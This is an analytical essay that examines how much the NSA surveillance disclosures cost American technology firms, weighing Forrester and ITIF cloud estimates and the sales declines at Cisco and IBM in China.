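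Forrester asked companies only about cuts they had made to internet-based services in the past year because of security concerns. Twenty-six percent said they had made such cuts, and Forrester asked 427 of them for their reasons. Of those 427, 34 percent named fear of spying by intelligence agencies. Others cited local laws on where data may be kept, or a preference for domestic suppliers.

SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015) got the 9 percent in its headline by multiplying the two percentages. The Register doubted this method because Forrester had not explained how the two samples were related. The arithmetic seems sound to me. The second sample of 427 is 25.6 percent of the first sample of 1,668, so the second question must have gone to everyone who answered yes to the first.

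The 9 percent figure is still a rough guide. "Dump" overstates it, because a company that merely trimmed its spending also counted. But some of the local laws and domestic preferences may themselves have been reactions to the disclosures, so the share of companies that cut spending because of the disclosures probably lies between 9 and 26 percent.

Fifty-three percent of the foreign respondents said they would not trust American companies with any critical business data, twice the share that had cut spending. Nextgov reported that only 8 percent would trust an American outsourcer with their intellectual property and 4 percent with patient records. Without answers to the same questions from before June 2013, we can't tell how much of this distrust was new. Almost a third also worried about spying by other countries, including their own. That gives some support to Staten's argument about foreign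 providers, but it doesn't show that those providers lost sales.

### From a quarter of customers to $500 million

*Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) put the total loss in potential revenue at $47 billion over three years. Cloud services and platforms made up "just over $500 million" of that between 2014 and 2016, and traditional outsourcing accounts for nearly all the rest. Forrester kept the calculation behind a paywall, and its public summaries don't explain how it turned survey answers into dollars.

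The cloud figure covers the same kind of company, the same customers and the same years as ITIF's estimate, so the two can be compared directly.

| Loss to American cloud providers, 2014 to 2016 | Amount | Multiple of the survey-based figure |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, high case | $35.0bn | 70 |
| ITIF, low case | $21.5bn | 43 |
| ITIF, high case without advertising | $19.0bn | 38 |
| ITIF, low case without advertising | $11.7bn | 23 |
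| Forrester's 2015 estimate | just over $0.5bn | 1 |

Castro worked from a survey in which 10 percent of foreign respondents had cancelled a project, and Forrester found that at least as many had cut their spending. The gap therefore doesn't come from customers' behaviour and must come mostly from how each turned the number of affected companies into a dollar loss.

One of Forrester's two reasons for the small loss was that respondents kept only about a third of their data outside their own facilities, so there was little to withdraw. This explains why customers could leave easily, but it is little help in estimating how much providers lost. If a manufacturer in Lyon moves all its outside data from an American host to a French one, it moves only a third of its data, but the American host loses the whole account.

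The more convincing reason is that customers could encrypt their data and keep paying American providers, as Staten had recommended in 2013. In Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, more than 90 percent of those surveyed said the leak had led them to use more encryption. ChannelWeb's *PRISM impact on cloud was 'overblown'* quotes Ferrara's claim that Forrester's earlier view "has been proven out", which is fair for Staten's post but not for the press notice.

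Even so, $500 million looks too low. On Castro's figures, American providers would have sold about $118 billion of cloud services abroad, excluding advertising, over the three years without the disclosures. $500 million is 0.4 percent of that. If the 26 percent of companies that cut spending were typical customers, their average cut was less than 2 percent. Counting only the 9 percent who feared spying, it was about 5 percent. People who report that their company has "halted or reduced" its spending usually mean a larger cut than this. Forrester may have defined cloud services much more narrowly than Gartner did, or the companies that cut spending may have been small customers.

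If 9 percent of customers instead cut their spending by a quarter, the loss would be $2.6 billion, and if 26 percent did, it would be $7.6 billion. Applying Staten's 3 to 5 percent to the same sales gives $3.5 billion to $5.9 billion. All of these are well below ITIF's range even without advertising, so Castro's estimate was probably too high by a factor of two or more. But the factor of 43 to 70 depends on a calculation that outsiders can't check.

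The 2015 estimate was also a projection. Respondents described the year to mid-2014, and Forrester extended their answers to the end of 2016. The Times had pointed out that most companies were tied to multi-year contracts, so some that wanted to leave could not yet have done so. Staten told the same newspaper that he had read requests for proposals in which German companies deliberately excluded American bidders such as IBM. If such a company had never bought from IBM, it would not have reported a cut in spending, even though IBM had lost a chance to win its business. On the other hand, some companies that paused purchases in 2013 may have resumed them by 2015.

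### Why $45 billion and $47 billion nearly match

The US part of Staten's 2013 estimate was $45 billion, close to Forrester's survey-based total of $47 billion in 2015. A reader comparing the two might conclude that the worst case came true almost exactly.

The $45 billion and the $47 billion are close only by coincidence. All of the $45 billion was cloud revenue, and $10 billion of it came from American customers, whom the 2015 estimate doesn't cover. About $46.5 billion of the $47 billion was outsourcing revenue, and Staten had assumed that American outsourcers would lose nothing. He gave no reason for leaving them out, and foreign customers who distrusted American cloud providers would presumably distrust American outsourcers too. If he had applied his three-to-one ratio to them, he would have added another $105 billion, and the 2015 figure for outsourcing would have been less than half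 of that.

Comparing $47 billion with $180 billion is no better. Telecompaper's *US vendors lose USD 47 bln in sales after NSA leak* and FOSS Force's *What's the Cost of NSA Spying?* both did this, and the latter described the $180 billion as a hit to the "stateside tech industry". *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad* (Henderson, 2015) compared the $500 million with a forecast that American cloud providers could lose $180 billion, which would make the forecast 360 times too high. But Forrester's 2013 worst case for those providers was $45 billion, not $180 billion.

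The outsourcing figure deserves more doubt than it got in 2015, since it makes up 99 percent of the total and is 93 times the cloud figure. If the outsourcing market was three times the size of the cloud market, and American firms held a similar share of both, the figures imply that outsourcers lost sales at about 30 times the rate that cloud providers did. Outsourcers do handle sensitive records under large contracts, which could explain some of the difference. But Forrester asked about "internet-based services", giving cloud and online outsourcing as examples, and a bank that pays IBM to run its mainframes might not have thought of that contract when it answered.

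## How much of Cisco's decline in China and emerging markets was due to distrust?

ITIF and Forrester relied on customer surveys, whereas Cisco reported actual orders, in several cases by country. On 13 November 2013, five months after the first PRISM stories, the company told analysts that orders had fallen by 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia, and that its revenue would shrink by 8 to 10 percent in the next quarter.

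Distrust probably explains only a small part of Cisco's decline in China and emerging markets. Orders from Mexico and India fell by exactly as much as orders from China, and American phone companies cut back too. China also brought in less than 5 percent of Cisco's revenue, so the whole decline there was worth at most about $107 million, while Cisco's total orders that quarter were $600 million to $700 million below what it had expected. The case for a real loss in China is stronger for the summer of 2014, but by then the United States and China were also in an open dispute over hacking.

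### Orders by country

Cisco's financial year ends in late July, so its "first quarter of 2014" ran from August to October 2013. A few weeks after each quarter, executives hold a call with analysts and compare the quarter's orders with those of a year earlier. The figures below come from these calls, starting with Cisco's *Q2 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013) and ending with its *Q4 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014).

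| Quarter | China | India | Mexico | Brazil | Russia | All emerging countries | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012 – Jan 2013 | about −4% | over +50% | – | – | – | +6% | 0% |
| Feb – Apr 2013 | +8% | +29% | +4% | +14% | +16% | +13% | +4% |
| May – Jul 2013 | −6% | +19% | up by 10% or more | about 0% | about 0% | +8% | +4% |
| Aug – Oct 2013 | −18% | −18% | −18% | −25% | −30% | −12% | −4% |
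| Nov 2013 – Jan 2014 | −8% | – | – | – | – | −3% | −4% |
| Feb – Apr 2014 | −8% | −1% | −3% | −27% | −28% | −7% | about 0% |
| May – Jul 2014 | −23% | +18% | – | −13% | −30% | −9% | +1% |

The country figures for February to April 2013 come from a trade report, *Cisco posts revenues for the third quarter of 2013*, which calls them revenue, but they are almost certainly orders. The report gives 13 percent growth for all emerging countries, the same figure that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, later gave for orders in that quarter. Associated Press' *Cisco 3Q net income rises 14 percent (Update)* (2013) also reported at the time that orders from Russia, Brazil, China and Mexico had improved.

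For November 2013 to January 2014, Cisco's *Q2 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2014) gives a single figure for Brazil, Russia, India, China and Mexico together, a fall of 10 percent. eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets* misreads this as a fall of 12 percent for the first four and 10 percent for Mexico.

Cisco's orders from China were already falling before the Snowden disclosures. In February 2013 Chambers said they were down by about 4 percent and that the decline might last for several quarters. He also named China among the places where Cisco's router business was struggling. Friction over security also predated the disclosures. In late 2012 China Unicom, a state-owned phone company, had reportedly replaced Cisco routers in part of its main network. The 8 percent rise in the next quarter makes it hard to say which way the business was heading in June 2013, but Cisco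 itself expected China to stay weak for a while.

Many reports treated these figures as revenue. MacSurfer's *Cisco's results reveal its struggles in the emerging markets* described an 18 percent fall in Cisco's "revenue in China", and TelecomLead did the same with the 8 percent fall reported in February 2014. Both figures were for product orders, which can move differently from revenue. From August to October 2013, Cisco's total product orders fell by 4 percent while its revenue rose by 2 percent. From May to July 2014, orders from Asia Pacific, Japan and China fell by 7 percent, but revenue from the region rose by 1 percent.

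### What Cisco's executives said about the NSA

On the November 2013 call, Barclays analyst Ben Reitzes asked whether concern about NSA snooping was hurting Cisco. He had noticed that Cisco's business was down even more in Russia than in China, and he wondered whether foreign customers were reconsidering American brands.

According to Cisco's *Q1 2014 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), Chambers said the issue was having an impact in China, but that its effect on emerging countries as a whole was "fairly nominal". He thought economies and decision-making were slowing in those countries. Rob Lloyd, who ran development and sales, said the issue was "not having material impact" but was causing more customers to pause and rethink decisions, and he thought Cisco's results reflected this.

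Lloyd's answer can be consistent, even though it sounds contradictory. Companies call a loss material when it is large enough to matter to an investor. A loss of $100 million in one quarter would be serious for Cisco's managers in Beijing but less than 1 percent of the company's $12.1 billion in revenue.

Later, Kulbinder Garcha of Credit Suisse said that China seemed to be more than an economic problem and asked how Chambers would fix something so political. Chambers answered his questions about forecasts and new products but not the one about China. On the next call, in February 2014, he attributed the 8 percent fall to "economic and political dynamics" and did not mention the NSA. CRN's *Cisco Profit, Sales See Big Drop In Q2* used a remark about spying from the previous quarter. In August 2014, when orders from China fell by 23 percent, neither the executives nor the analysts raised the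 subject.

These statements are useful evidence because Cisco's managers heard from their own sales staff why customers were holding back. But the managers had mixed motives, since blaming the NSA would have excused a bad quarter but also told every other foreign customer that buyers were leaving over security. Chambers was generally inclined to reassure. On the same November call, he said investors would be "shocked" if Cisco dropped its target of 5 to 7 percent annual growth after one bad quarter, but CRN reports that Cisco cut it to 3 to 6 percent a month later.

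Chambers had the opposite incentive in his letter to President Obama of 15 May 2014, which warned of lost sales if the allegations about intercepted routers were true. A day earlier he had told investors that the trouble in emerging markets was mainly economic. The two statements are compatible, since he was describing past orders to the investors and future ones to the president. But Cisco had not yet reported results for any quarter that included the publication of the photographs, so the letter isn't evidence that they had already driven customers away.

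### The other causes

Cisco gave several other reasons for its poor results from August to October 2013, and it attached numbers to most of them.

**Weak emerging economies.** Cisco's orders from emerging countries went from growing 13 percent to shrinking 12 percent in two quarters. These countries bought more than a fifth of Cisco's products, and Chambers calculated that the swing took four to five percentage points off the company's growth. He said other chief executives were seeing the same thing, and that companies in Brazil were reporting that their own sales were slowing.

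Orders from phone and cable companies, which Cisco calls service providers, fell 13 percent worldwide. Cisco had been turning down unprofitable deals for set-top boxes, the devices that connect televisions to cable services. Orders for the boxes, which made up about a fifth of the group's total, fell 20 percent, enough alone to take four to five points off the group's growth. Cisco had also just launched two new families of high-end routers, which customers were testing before they bought. Chambers admitted that Cisco had lost market share in some cheaper equipment too.

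Much of the US federal government shut down for part of October 2013, which cost Cisco about $50 million in federal business. Chambers believed that the shutdown and the fight over the debt limit had also shaken companies' confidence. The letter to shareholders in Cisco's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) lists the shutdown, a possible US default and the slowdown in emerging countries among the problems at the start of the year.

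The fall in orders from phone and cable companies is the best evidence that much of Cisco's weakness had nothing to do with foreign distrust. Their US orders fell by 10 percent, and it is hard to see why an American cable company would avoid Cisco over the NSA's spying on foreigners. Service providers made up about a quarter of Cisco's business, so the 13 percent fall in their orders overall would take roughly three points off total orders, which fell by four. These three points can't simply be added to the four to five points from emerging countries, because phone companies in Brazil and India are counted in both.

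The timing of the decline is less informative about its cause than it looks. Chambers said that in mid-September Cisco still expected to meet its forecast, but that in the last two weeks of October it closed hundreds of millions of dollars less business than usual. All ten of its largest emerging markets missed their forecasts. A sudden drop in so many countries at once suggests a common economic cause. But Cisco normally closes many deals at the end of a quarter, so the unease customers had felt since June might have affected the figures only when they failed to sign in October.

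### An upper bound for China

We can estimate the most Cisco could have lost in China without knowing why customers stayed away. In Cisco's *Q4 2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), Chambers says that China accounts for less than 5 percent of total revenue. Cisco's revenue from August to October 2013 was $12.1 billion, up 2 percent from about $11.9 billion a year earlier. China's share of the earlier figure was less than $595 million, so an 18 percent fall in orders is worth at most about $107 million.

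Chambers said orders were $600 million to $700 million below what Cisco had expected. If distrust caused the entire fall in China, it accounted for 15 to 18 percent of the shortfall.

This comparison uses two baselines. The $107 million is a fall from the previous year, while the $600 million to $700 million is a shortfall against Cisco's forecast. If Cisco had expected orders from China to grow, its shortfall there was more than $107 million. The company did not publish a forecast for China, so the table shows three possible counterfactuals. The last column applies the same method to the four quarters from August 2013 to July 2014, taking China as 5 percent of the previous year's $48.6 billion in revenue, spread evenly over the year.

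| Orders from China without the disclosures | Loss, Aug – Oct 2013 | Share of the $600m–$700m shortfall | Loss, Aug 2013 – Jul 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by 8%, as in Feb – Apr 2013 | $155m | 22–26% | $541m |
| Stay level | $107m | 15–18% | $346m |
| Fall by 4%, as in Nov 2012 – Jan 2013 | $83m | 12–14% | $249m |

The largest yearly figure is a little over 1 percent of Cisco's $47.1 billion revenue that year. All three are probably too high, because China's share of revenue was below 5 percent and the figures include the whole difference, whether or not the disclosures caused it. But they leave out later losses, such as lost sales of maintenance and upgrades.

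They also leave out other countries. Cisco's emerging markets, including China, bought about $1.9 billion of its products in a quarter, so the 12 percent decline there came to roughly $220 million. Distrust could explain all of that only if Chambers was badly wrong or misleading when he called its effect nominal. Even then, at least $380 million of the shortfall would need another explanation, unless Cisco had been counting on strong growth in those countries.

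Lost sales in China could explain only part of the fall in revenue that Cisco forecast. Converge Digest's *Cisco's Q2 revenue falls 8% YoY* reported that Cisco had predicted a fall of 8 to 10 percent because of lower demand in countries such as China, "due to fallout from the NSA scandal". The forecast covered the whole company, which had revenue of $12.1 billion a year earlier, so it meant a fall of $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. Cisco's quarterly revenue from China was less than $605 million. If every customer there had stopped buying, the company's revenue would have fallen by less than 5 percent.

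Chambers gave a different explanation for the size of the forecast fall. He said that an order Cisco fails to win in October reduces both that quarter's sales and the backlog (orders received but not yet delivered) at the start of the next quarter. He put the combined effect at $1.2 billion. Revenue did fall by 8 percent.

### Mexico and India as comparisons

The effect of distrust can be estimated by comparing China with countries where the disclosures mattered less. Cisco's orders from Mexico and India fell by 18 percent from August to October 2013, the same as its orders from China. If the declines in Mexico and India show what the slowdown alone would have done in China, distrust had no effect on Cisco's orders from China that quarter.

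Comparing the drops in growth supports the same conclusion as comparing the final growth rates, at least as strongly. Between the quarter before the disclosures and the quarter reported in November, growth in China fell 26 points, from 8 percent to minus 18 percent. It fell 22 points in Mexico, 39 in Brazil, 46 in Russia and 47 in India, so China's drop was the second smallest of the five.

There are two objections to this comparison. First, customers in Mexico and India may have distrusted Cisco too, which would make them a poor stand-in for a world without the disclosures. Lloyd's remark about customers pausing was not limited to China. Second, equal falls can have different causes. China's economy was still growing by more than 7 percent a year in 2013, far faster than Mexico's, so one might have expected Cisco to do better there. Distrust could explain why it did not. Chambers implied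 this in his answer to Reitzes, when he called the NSA a factor in China and blamed the economy elsewhere.

The effect of distrust is difficult to estimate from this comparison. If the economy alone would have reduced orders from China by half as much as orders from Mexico fell, distrust would account for the other 9 points of the decline, or about $54 million. Cisco's figures don't show that half is the right fraction, but the calculation gives a sense of how large an effect would be consistent with the comparison.

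Brazil is the other country where distrust had political backing, from President Rousseff. Cisco's orders there fell by 25 percent, 7 points more than in Mexico and India. In early 2014 they were still falling by 27 percent, when orders in the other two countries had nearly stopped falling. This would fit a government that steered its purchases away from American suppliers, but it would also fit a longer recession in Cisco's part of the Brazilian economy, and Chambers favoured something like that explanation. Orders in Russia fell even further. Chambers cited Russia's conflict with Ukraine among the problems of 2014, but that can't explain the 30 percent fall in 2013.

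Over the following months, India and Mexico recovered but China did not. Cisco reported that from February to April 2014, orders fell by 1 percent in India, 3 percent in Mexico and 8 percent in China. China was now 5 to 7 percentage points behind the two countries it had matched in the autumn, a gap worth at most about $43 million a quarter. This is modest evidence of a problem specific to China, which may have been distrust of American equipment or the replacement campaign that China had begun before 2013. The 8 percent fall also only reversed the 8 percent rise of a year earlier, leaving orders almost exactly where they had been in early 2012.

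### The fall after May 2014

Orders from China then fell by 23 percent, the worst result in the series. The quarter ended on 26 July 2014 (Cisco, 2014), so it was the first to include the weeks after two events in May. First, Greenwald's account of the intercepted routers came out, followed by the photographs. Then, on 19 May, the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Beijing rejected the charges.

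If orders from China would otherwise have kept falling by 8 percent, the two events together cost Cisco 15 points of growth, or at most $93 million in the quarter. They came a week apart, so we can't use quarterly figures to divide the loss between them. But we can look at customers that only one of the events should have affected.

The photographs were public, so if they had frightened buyers away from Cisco's equipment in general, orders should also have weakened in other countries where the NSA was unpopular, especially Germany. But German orders grew by 16 percent that quarter, up from 5 percent in the quarter before. British orders grew by 6 percent and Indian orders by 18 percent, and the decline in Brazil shrank by half. Cisco said nothing to suggest that European customers were holding back because of the photographs. German companies were reportedly shelving plans to use American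 cloud services in 2014, but they were buying more American network equipment.

The indictment was a grievance only for China, so it fits this pattern better. The Chinese government also owned the country's phone companies and largest banks, so it could have retaliated by cancelling orders within weeks. A private company that simply trusted Cisco less would probably have taken longer, because replacing a network takes months of planning.

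But Chinese buyers had more reason than German ones to take the photographs seriously, since China was a more likely target for the NSA's implants and had a large domestic supplier in Huawei. The photographs may also have made it easier for Beijing to answer the indictment by restricting American equipment on security grounds. If so, the loss required both distrust and retaliation, and there is no sensible way to divide it between them.

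Orders elsewhere in the region weaken the case that anything special happened in China. In emerging Asian countries other than China and India, orders fell by 34 percent in the same quarter, more than in China, which suggests that distrust did no damage in China, though Chambers mentioned that Thailand was in a political crisis and Indonesia was holding an election. He also thought India's new prime minister, Narendra Modi, had made businesses there more confident, so the 41-point gap between India and China overstates the damage from distrust.

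Distrust could have cost Cisco at most the whole 23 percent decline in China that quarter, about $143 million. A more reasonable ceiling is something near the $93 million, and the part due to the photographs alone was probably smaller. The cause matters for judging other products because a buyer who avoids a router that someone may have tampered with might react similarly to other equipment with hidden functions, whereas a state-owned company that cancels an order because of an indictment would have cancelled it however trustworthy the router was.

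### Whether China recovered

In the summer of 2014, more than a year after the disclosures, Cisco's orders from China were 23 percent lower than a year earlier and about 28 percent lower than two years earlier. Chambers said on the August call that he didn't expect emerging markets to return to growth for several quarters and that things could get worse.

Cisco as a whole did recover. Its revenue grew by 1 percent in the quarter reported in November 2014 (Huddleston, 2014, *Cisco's CFO is out as sales nudge forward but profits dip*) and by 3.9 percent, to $12.8 billion, in the quarter reported in August 2015 (Vanian, 2015, *Cisco's first earnings report with new CEO goes smoothly*). We can infer very little about China from this, because China accounted for less than 5 percent of Cisco's revenue. Another 20 percent fall there would have taken less than one percentage point off the company's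 growth, so Cisco could have grown by 3.9 percent whether or not its Chinese customers came back.

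## What did other American technology firms lose, and was China already replacing them?

Cisco published its orders by country, but few other American companies did. The fullest list of their losses is in *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (Castro and McQuinn, 2015), ITIF's follow-up to its cloud estimate. Castro and McQuinn wrote that the cost of surveillance would "likely far exceed ITIF's initial $35 billion estimate". They gave no new figure but listed companies that had lost business.

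Some foreign customers on the list seem to have left because of the NSA, but the list doesn't support a total above $35 billion. The largest loss on it with a published figure is IBM's in China, up to about $1 billion over a year. IBM gave other reasons for that loss, and the Chinese government had been trying to replace American servers since 2009.

### Could the total exceed $35 billion?

Castro and McQuinn reasoned that the 2013 estimate covered only cloud computing, and that the disclosures had since hurt the whole technology industry. The wider scope would make the total larger than the estimate only if the cloud loss had come close to it. Two months before their paper, Forrester had put the cloud loss at about $500 million. They do not mention this, although one of their endnotes cites an article that repeats the $180 billion figure.

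China brought in about 5 percent of IBM's revenue and slightly less than 5 percent of Cisco's, or about $7.4 billion a year combined. If both companies had lost every Chinese customer for three years, they would have lost about $22 billion in revenue. A total far above $35 billion would therefore require very large losses at other companies or in other countries, and the list gives a dollar figure for only one of them. Castro and McQuinn also expected foreign trade barriers to do damage for years. Those later losses could be large, but they can't be compared with an estimate that stops in 2016.

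### Who blamed the disclosures

The cases differ in whether the customer, the vendor or an outside commentator attributed the loss to distrust. A customer knows why it left, but a vendor has to infer the reason and may prefer one that excuses its own mistakes. An outside commentator usually has only the sales figure.

| Company | Reported loss | Who blamed the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Internet service for several German government departments | The customer |
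| Salesforce | A contract with a German insurance company | The customer |
| Boeing | Brazil's order for fighter jets | Press reports about the customer |
| Cisco | Part of its orders from China | The vendor |
| Qualcomm | Some sales in China, amount not given | The vendor, along with other causes |
| Servint | Foreign customers fell from 60 to nearly 30 percent of its business | The vendor |
| IBM | 22 percent of its revenue in China in one quarter | Commentators |
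| Microsoft and HP | Some sales in China, amount not given | Commentators |
| Salesforce | A quarterly deficit of $124 million | Commentators |

The clearest case of a lost customer is the German government's decision to drop Verizon. Castro and McQuinn, citing the Washington Post, report that the government feared the NSA could spy on its officials. Verizon already had the contract, so we don't have to guess whether it would have won it. They also note a Der Spiegel report that German intelligence cooperated closely with the NSA, so changing providers may have protected officials less than it seemed to, but Verizon still lost the business. They don't say how much the contract was worth.

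The evidence that Boeing lost a sale because of distrust is weaker. In December 2013, Brazil chose a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab over Boeing's. Castro and McQuinn, citing Reuters, attribute the choice to "concerns over NSA activities" but quote no Brazilian official. Boeing might have lost the bid anyway, so its expected loss from the distrust was less than the value of the order.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, appears twice in the table because Castro and McQuinn make two claims about it. They say a large German insurer turned the company down after the disclosures, which is a plausible loss of one contract. They also say Salesforce "suffered a $124 million deficit" in the quarter after the disclosures. A deficit means that costs exceeded revenue, and a company can run one while its sales are growing. They say Salesforce faced major sales losses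 but give no sales figure, and it's hard to see how one insurer's contract could account for much of $124 million in a single quarter.

Servint, a web host in Virginia, reported the largest change, a fall in the foreign share of its business from 60 to 30 percent. If its American business stayed the same size, it lost about 70 percent of its foreign business. But the share would also have halved if foreign business had stayed level and American business had grown to three and a half times its size. Castro and McQuinn blame the whole change on "European outrage", but the percentages alone can't show how much of it came from growth at home.

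Birst, a business software company, found that European customers did not want their data in North America. Castro and McQuinn write that it was "forced to partner with a European-based company", but the article they cite is titled *Birst partners with AWS in Ireland in direct response to NSA concerns*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, so the partner was an American company with a data centre in Ireland. The customers apparently cared more about where the servers were than who owned them. Birst had to pay for the arrangement, but other American firms may have lost nothing.

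Qualcomm's chief executive said in late 2013 that the disclosures were hurting its business in China, where it still expected sales to grow. *China's "Server Sinification" Campaign for Import Substitution* (Barrett, 2015) reports that he also blamed American restrictions on Chinese companies, a point Castro and McQuinn leave out. A Reuters article in Reason's *US Tech Companies Working To Address 'Snowden Effect' in China* (2014) adds that Qualcomm, IBM and Cisco were trying to settle Chinese investigations into their prices. No published figures separate the effects of these three causes.

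Castro and McQuinn also overstate what Cisco said. They write that its chief executive named the NSA as "the factor" behind steep falls in sales, but quote him calling it "a factor in China".

Castro and McQuinn write that IBM, Microsoft and HP "have reported diminished sales in China as a result of the NSA revelations", but their source is New America's 2014 report, not the companies' accounts. There is better evidence for Microsoft. On 16 May 2014 China's central procurement office barred Windows 8 from government computers. Cendrowski's *Why China is making life miserable for big U.S. tech* (2015) reports that the government cited security, while Barrett found that the office described the ban as part of an energy-efficiency policy. Three days after the ban, the Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese officers. Barrett thought the timing suggested a link, but the ban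 can't have been a response to the charges unless Beijing knew about them in advance. Four days before the ban, the Guardian had published Greenwald's account of the intercepted routers.

### IBM in China

IBM's revenue in China fell by 22 percent in the third quarter of 2013. Hardware sales, about 40 percent of its business there, fell by about 40 percent. Many commentators blamed the NSA, including Richter (2013) in *NSA Revelations Kill IBM Hardware Sales In China*.

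In IBM's *Q3 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript* (2013), chief financial officer Mark Loughridge gave a different explanation. He said Chinese state-owned companies and government offices had put off purchases until they saw the economic reform plan that China's leaders were preparing for November. He repeated this to several analysts and expected demand to stay weak until after March 2014.

Loughridge also estimated how much the pause had cost. The technology market in developing countries was growing by about 5 percent, while IBM's revenue there was shrinking by 5 percent, a gap of 10 points. Without the fall in Chinese hardware sales, IBM's revenue in those countries would have been flat, so he attributed five points to the pause in China and the other five to IBM's own poor execution. This calculation assumes that the pause caused the entire fall in Chinese hardware sales. If some customers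 stayed away because of the NSA, the calculation wrongly attributed their lost orders to the pause.

IBM's later results are a better test of his explanation. They come from IBM's *Form 8-K* (2014) and from Barrett.

| Quarter | IBM's revenue in China, against a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Jul – Sep 2012 | +19% |
| Jul – Sep 2013 | −22% |
| Oct – Dec 2013 | −23% |
| Jan – Mar 2014 | −20% |
| Apr – Jun 2014 | −11% |

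Customers waiting for the plan probably explain some of the fall in late 2013, but not a decline that lasted a year. If they had only been waiting, some of the delayed orders should have arrived in the first half of 2014. Yet from April to June 2014 IBM still sold 11 percent less in China than in the same months of 2013, most of which came before the disclosures. Martin Schroeter, who had replaced Loughridge, had warned in January that China was "not going to rebound immediately", according to The Fiscal Times' *IBM misses revenue targets again after stumbling in China*. In October 2014 Fortune's *China's slowness in moving to the cloud hits IBM* reported that IBM had disappointed again in China, even compared with a poor quarter a year earlier.

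Distrust could explain the rest, but so could weak demand for IBM's hardware worldwide. About two-thirds of the fall in IBM's hardware revenue in the third quarter of 2013 happened outside China. In the next quarter, worldwide hardware revenue dropped by 26 percent, partly because many customers had bought new mainframes a year earlier. Lincoln Daily News reported that some analysts blamed a backlash against American spying for weak demand in emerging economies, while Andrew Bartels of Forrester blamed poor markets and local competition. IBM's revenue in Latin America grew in both quarters, led by Brazil in the second. If Brazilian buyers were avoiding American suppliers over the NSA, as Cisco's orders might suggest, they don't seem to have avoided IBM.

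The 22 percent fall in IBM's Chinese revenue also looks worse than it was because it followed a 19 percent jump in the third quarter of 2012. Revenue was about 7 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2011.

IBM's total revenue in the third quarter of 2012 was $24.7 billion, according to CRN. China's 5 percent share was worth about $1.2 billion, so a 22 percent fall was worth about $270 million. Over the four quarters of decline in the table, the same method gives a loss of a little under $1 billion. Measured against the previous year's sales, that is the most distrust could have cost IBM in China, though the figure would be higher if the business would otherwise have grown. IBM's overall revenue fell by 4 percent, and China accounted for about one of those four points. Net income rose by 6 percent, so Lawfare was wrong to write that the fall in China had caused a 4 percent drop in IBM's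 overall profit.

A Louisiana pension fund that owned IBM shares tried to prove in court that the NSA had caused the fall. It sued in December 2013, claiming that IBM had cooperated with the agency and hidden how much Chinese business it lost as a result. IBM's general counsel called the claim "a wild conspiracy theory" (Weber 2013, *Louisiana Sheriffs' Pension and Relief Fund v. IBM*). The fund dropped the case the following May, after what its lawyer described as an extensive investigation in the United States and China (Stempel, *Shareholder ends lawsuit against IBM over China risks, NSA scandal*). The lawyer would not say what the investigation had found. The fund had a strong financial reason to find Chinese customers who had left over the NSA, so its withdrawal is slight evidence against the idea that the NSA caused the fall. But the fund also had to prove that IBM had misled investors,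 and the case could have failed on that point even if customers had left for that reason.

### De-IOE before and after June 2013

Barrett dates China's campaign to replace foreign servers to 2009, four years before the disclosures. IBM, Oracle and HP then dominated the Chinese server market. The government thought that depending on them put Chinese information at risk and that they charged too much. The campaign became known as de-IOE, after IBM, Oracle and EMC, a maker of data storage equipment. Castro and McQuinn describe it as an effort to persuade state-owned banks to stop buying from those three companies.

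China was already replacing some American equipment before the Snowden disclosures. Its postal savings bank began testing and adopting servers from Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer, in March 2013. China Unicom replaced Cisco routers in 2012 after a US congressional committee warned that Huawei's equipment might be a security risk, according to International Business Times' *Growing Chinese Animosity Following PRISM Revelations Could Threaten Tech Firms' Prospects*. Retaliation for the treatment of Huawei was therefore another motive that predated the disclosures.

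After June 2013, officials and state newspapers began citing the NSA to justify the campaign. On 25 June the People's Daily accused the agency of attacking Chinese networks for 15 years. Official media attacked a group of American technology companies as "guardian warriors" and called Cisco the most horrible of them. Richter reported that a source had told Reuters the government would investigate security problems with foreign systems because "the Prism scandal implies security problems", but no ministry confirmed this. In September 2013 Chinese firms formed an alliance to develop servers under the industry ministry's direction.

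Rhodium Group's *Eight Guardian Warriors* argued that Chinese objections to American technology had been ideological until PRISM added a fear of espionage. Barrett's account suggests that this overstates the change, because information security was already one of the government's reasons for replacing servers, although the disclosures gave the government much better evidence of the risk.

Pressure on IBM grew after the American charges of May 2014. On 27 May a Chinese newspaper reported that the central bank and the finance ministry were encouraging banks to replace IBM servers with Chinese ones, and linked this to an "escalating spying dispute". The same day, Inspur launched a plan to replace IBM's small servers and claimed that 80 IBM employees had joined it. By August, IBM had agreed to supply Inspur with processors and to let it sell servers with IBM's database software installed. Under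 this arrangement IBM would lose the server sale but keep some of the revenue, so counting the American servers replaced by Chinese ones would overstate its loss.

China also proposed rules that would have forced companies selling equipment to its banks to hand over their source code, but it suspended the rules in April 2015 under American pressure. Industry analysts told Cendrowski that Chinese companies were still years away from matching equipment like Cisco's.

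### The government purchase list

China's central procurement office keeps a list of products that government bodies may buy in smaller purchases. Cisco had 60 products on it in 2012 and none in 2014, according to a Reuters analysis that Castro and McQuinn cite. Apple, Citrix and Intel's McAfee security business also disappeared from the list. The number of approved foreign brands fell by a third, according to Cendrowski.

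This is the most concrete evidence that the Chinese government turned away from American products, but it doesn't show why. Castro and McQuinn write only that "some believe" the disclosures were the reason. The count of 60 dates from 2012, so some of Cisco's products could have come off the list before June 2013. Intel told Cendrowski that McAfee had not applied to be on that year's list, so at least one vendor was missing by its own choice.

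The list is also a poor guide to lost sales. It covers only small contracts, and Cisco said it could still sell to Chinese government bodies. Cendrowski's article first called the removals a ban and later corrected this. Apple had record sales in the same period, largely because of the iPhone 6 in China, where most of its buyers were consumers. Cisco's sales in China were still falling, by 19 percent in the quarter it reported in February 2015, but the list probably caused little of the decline.

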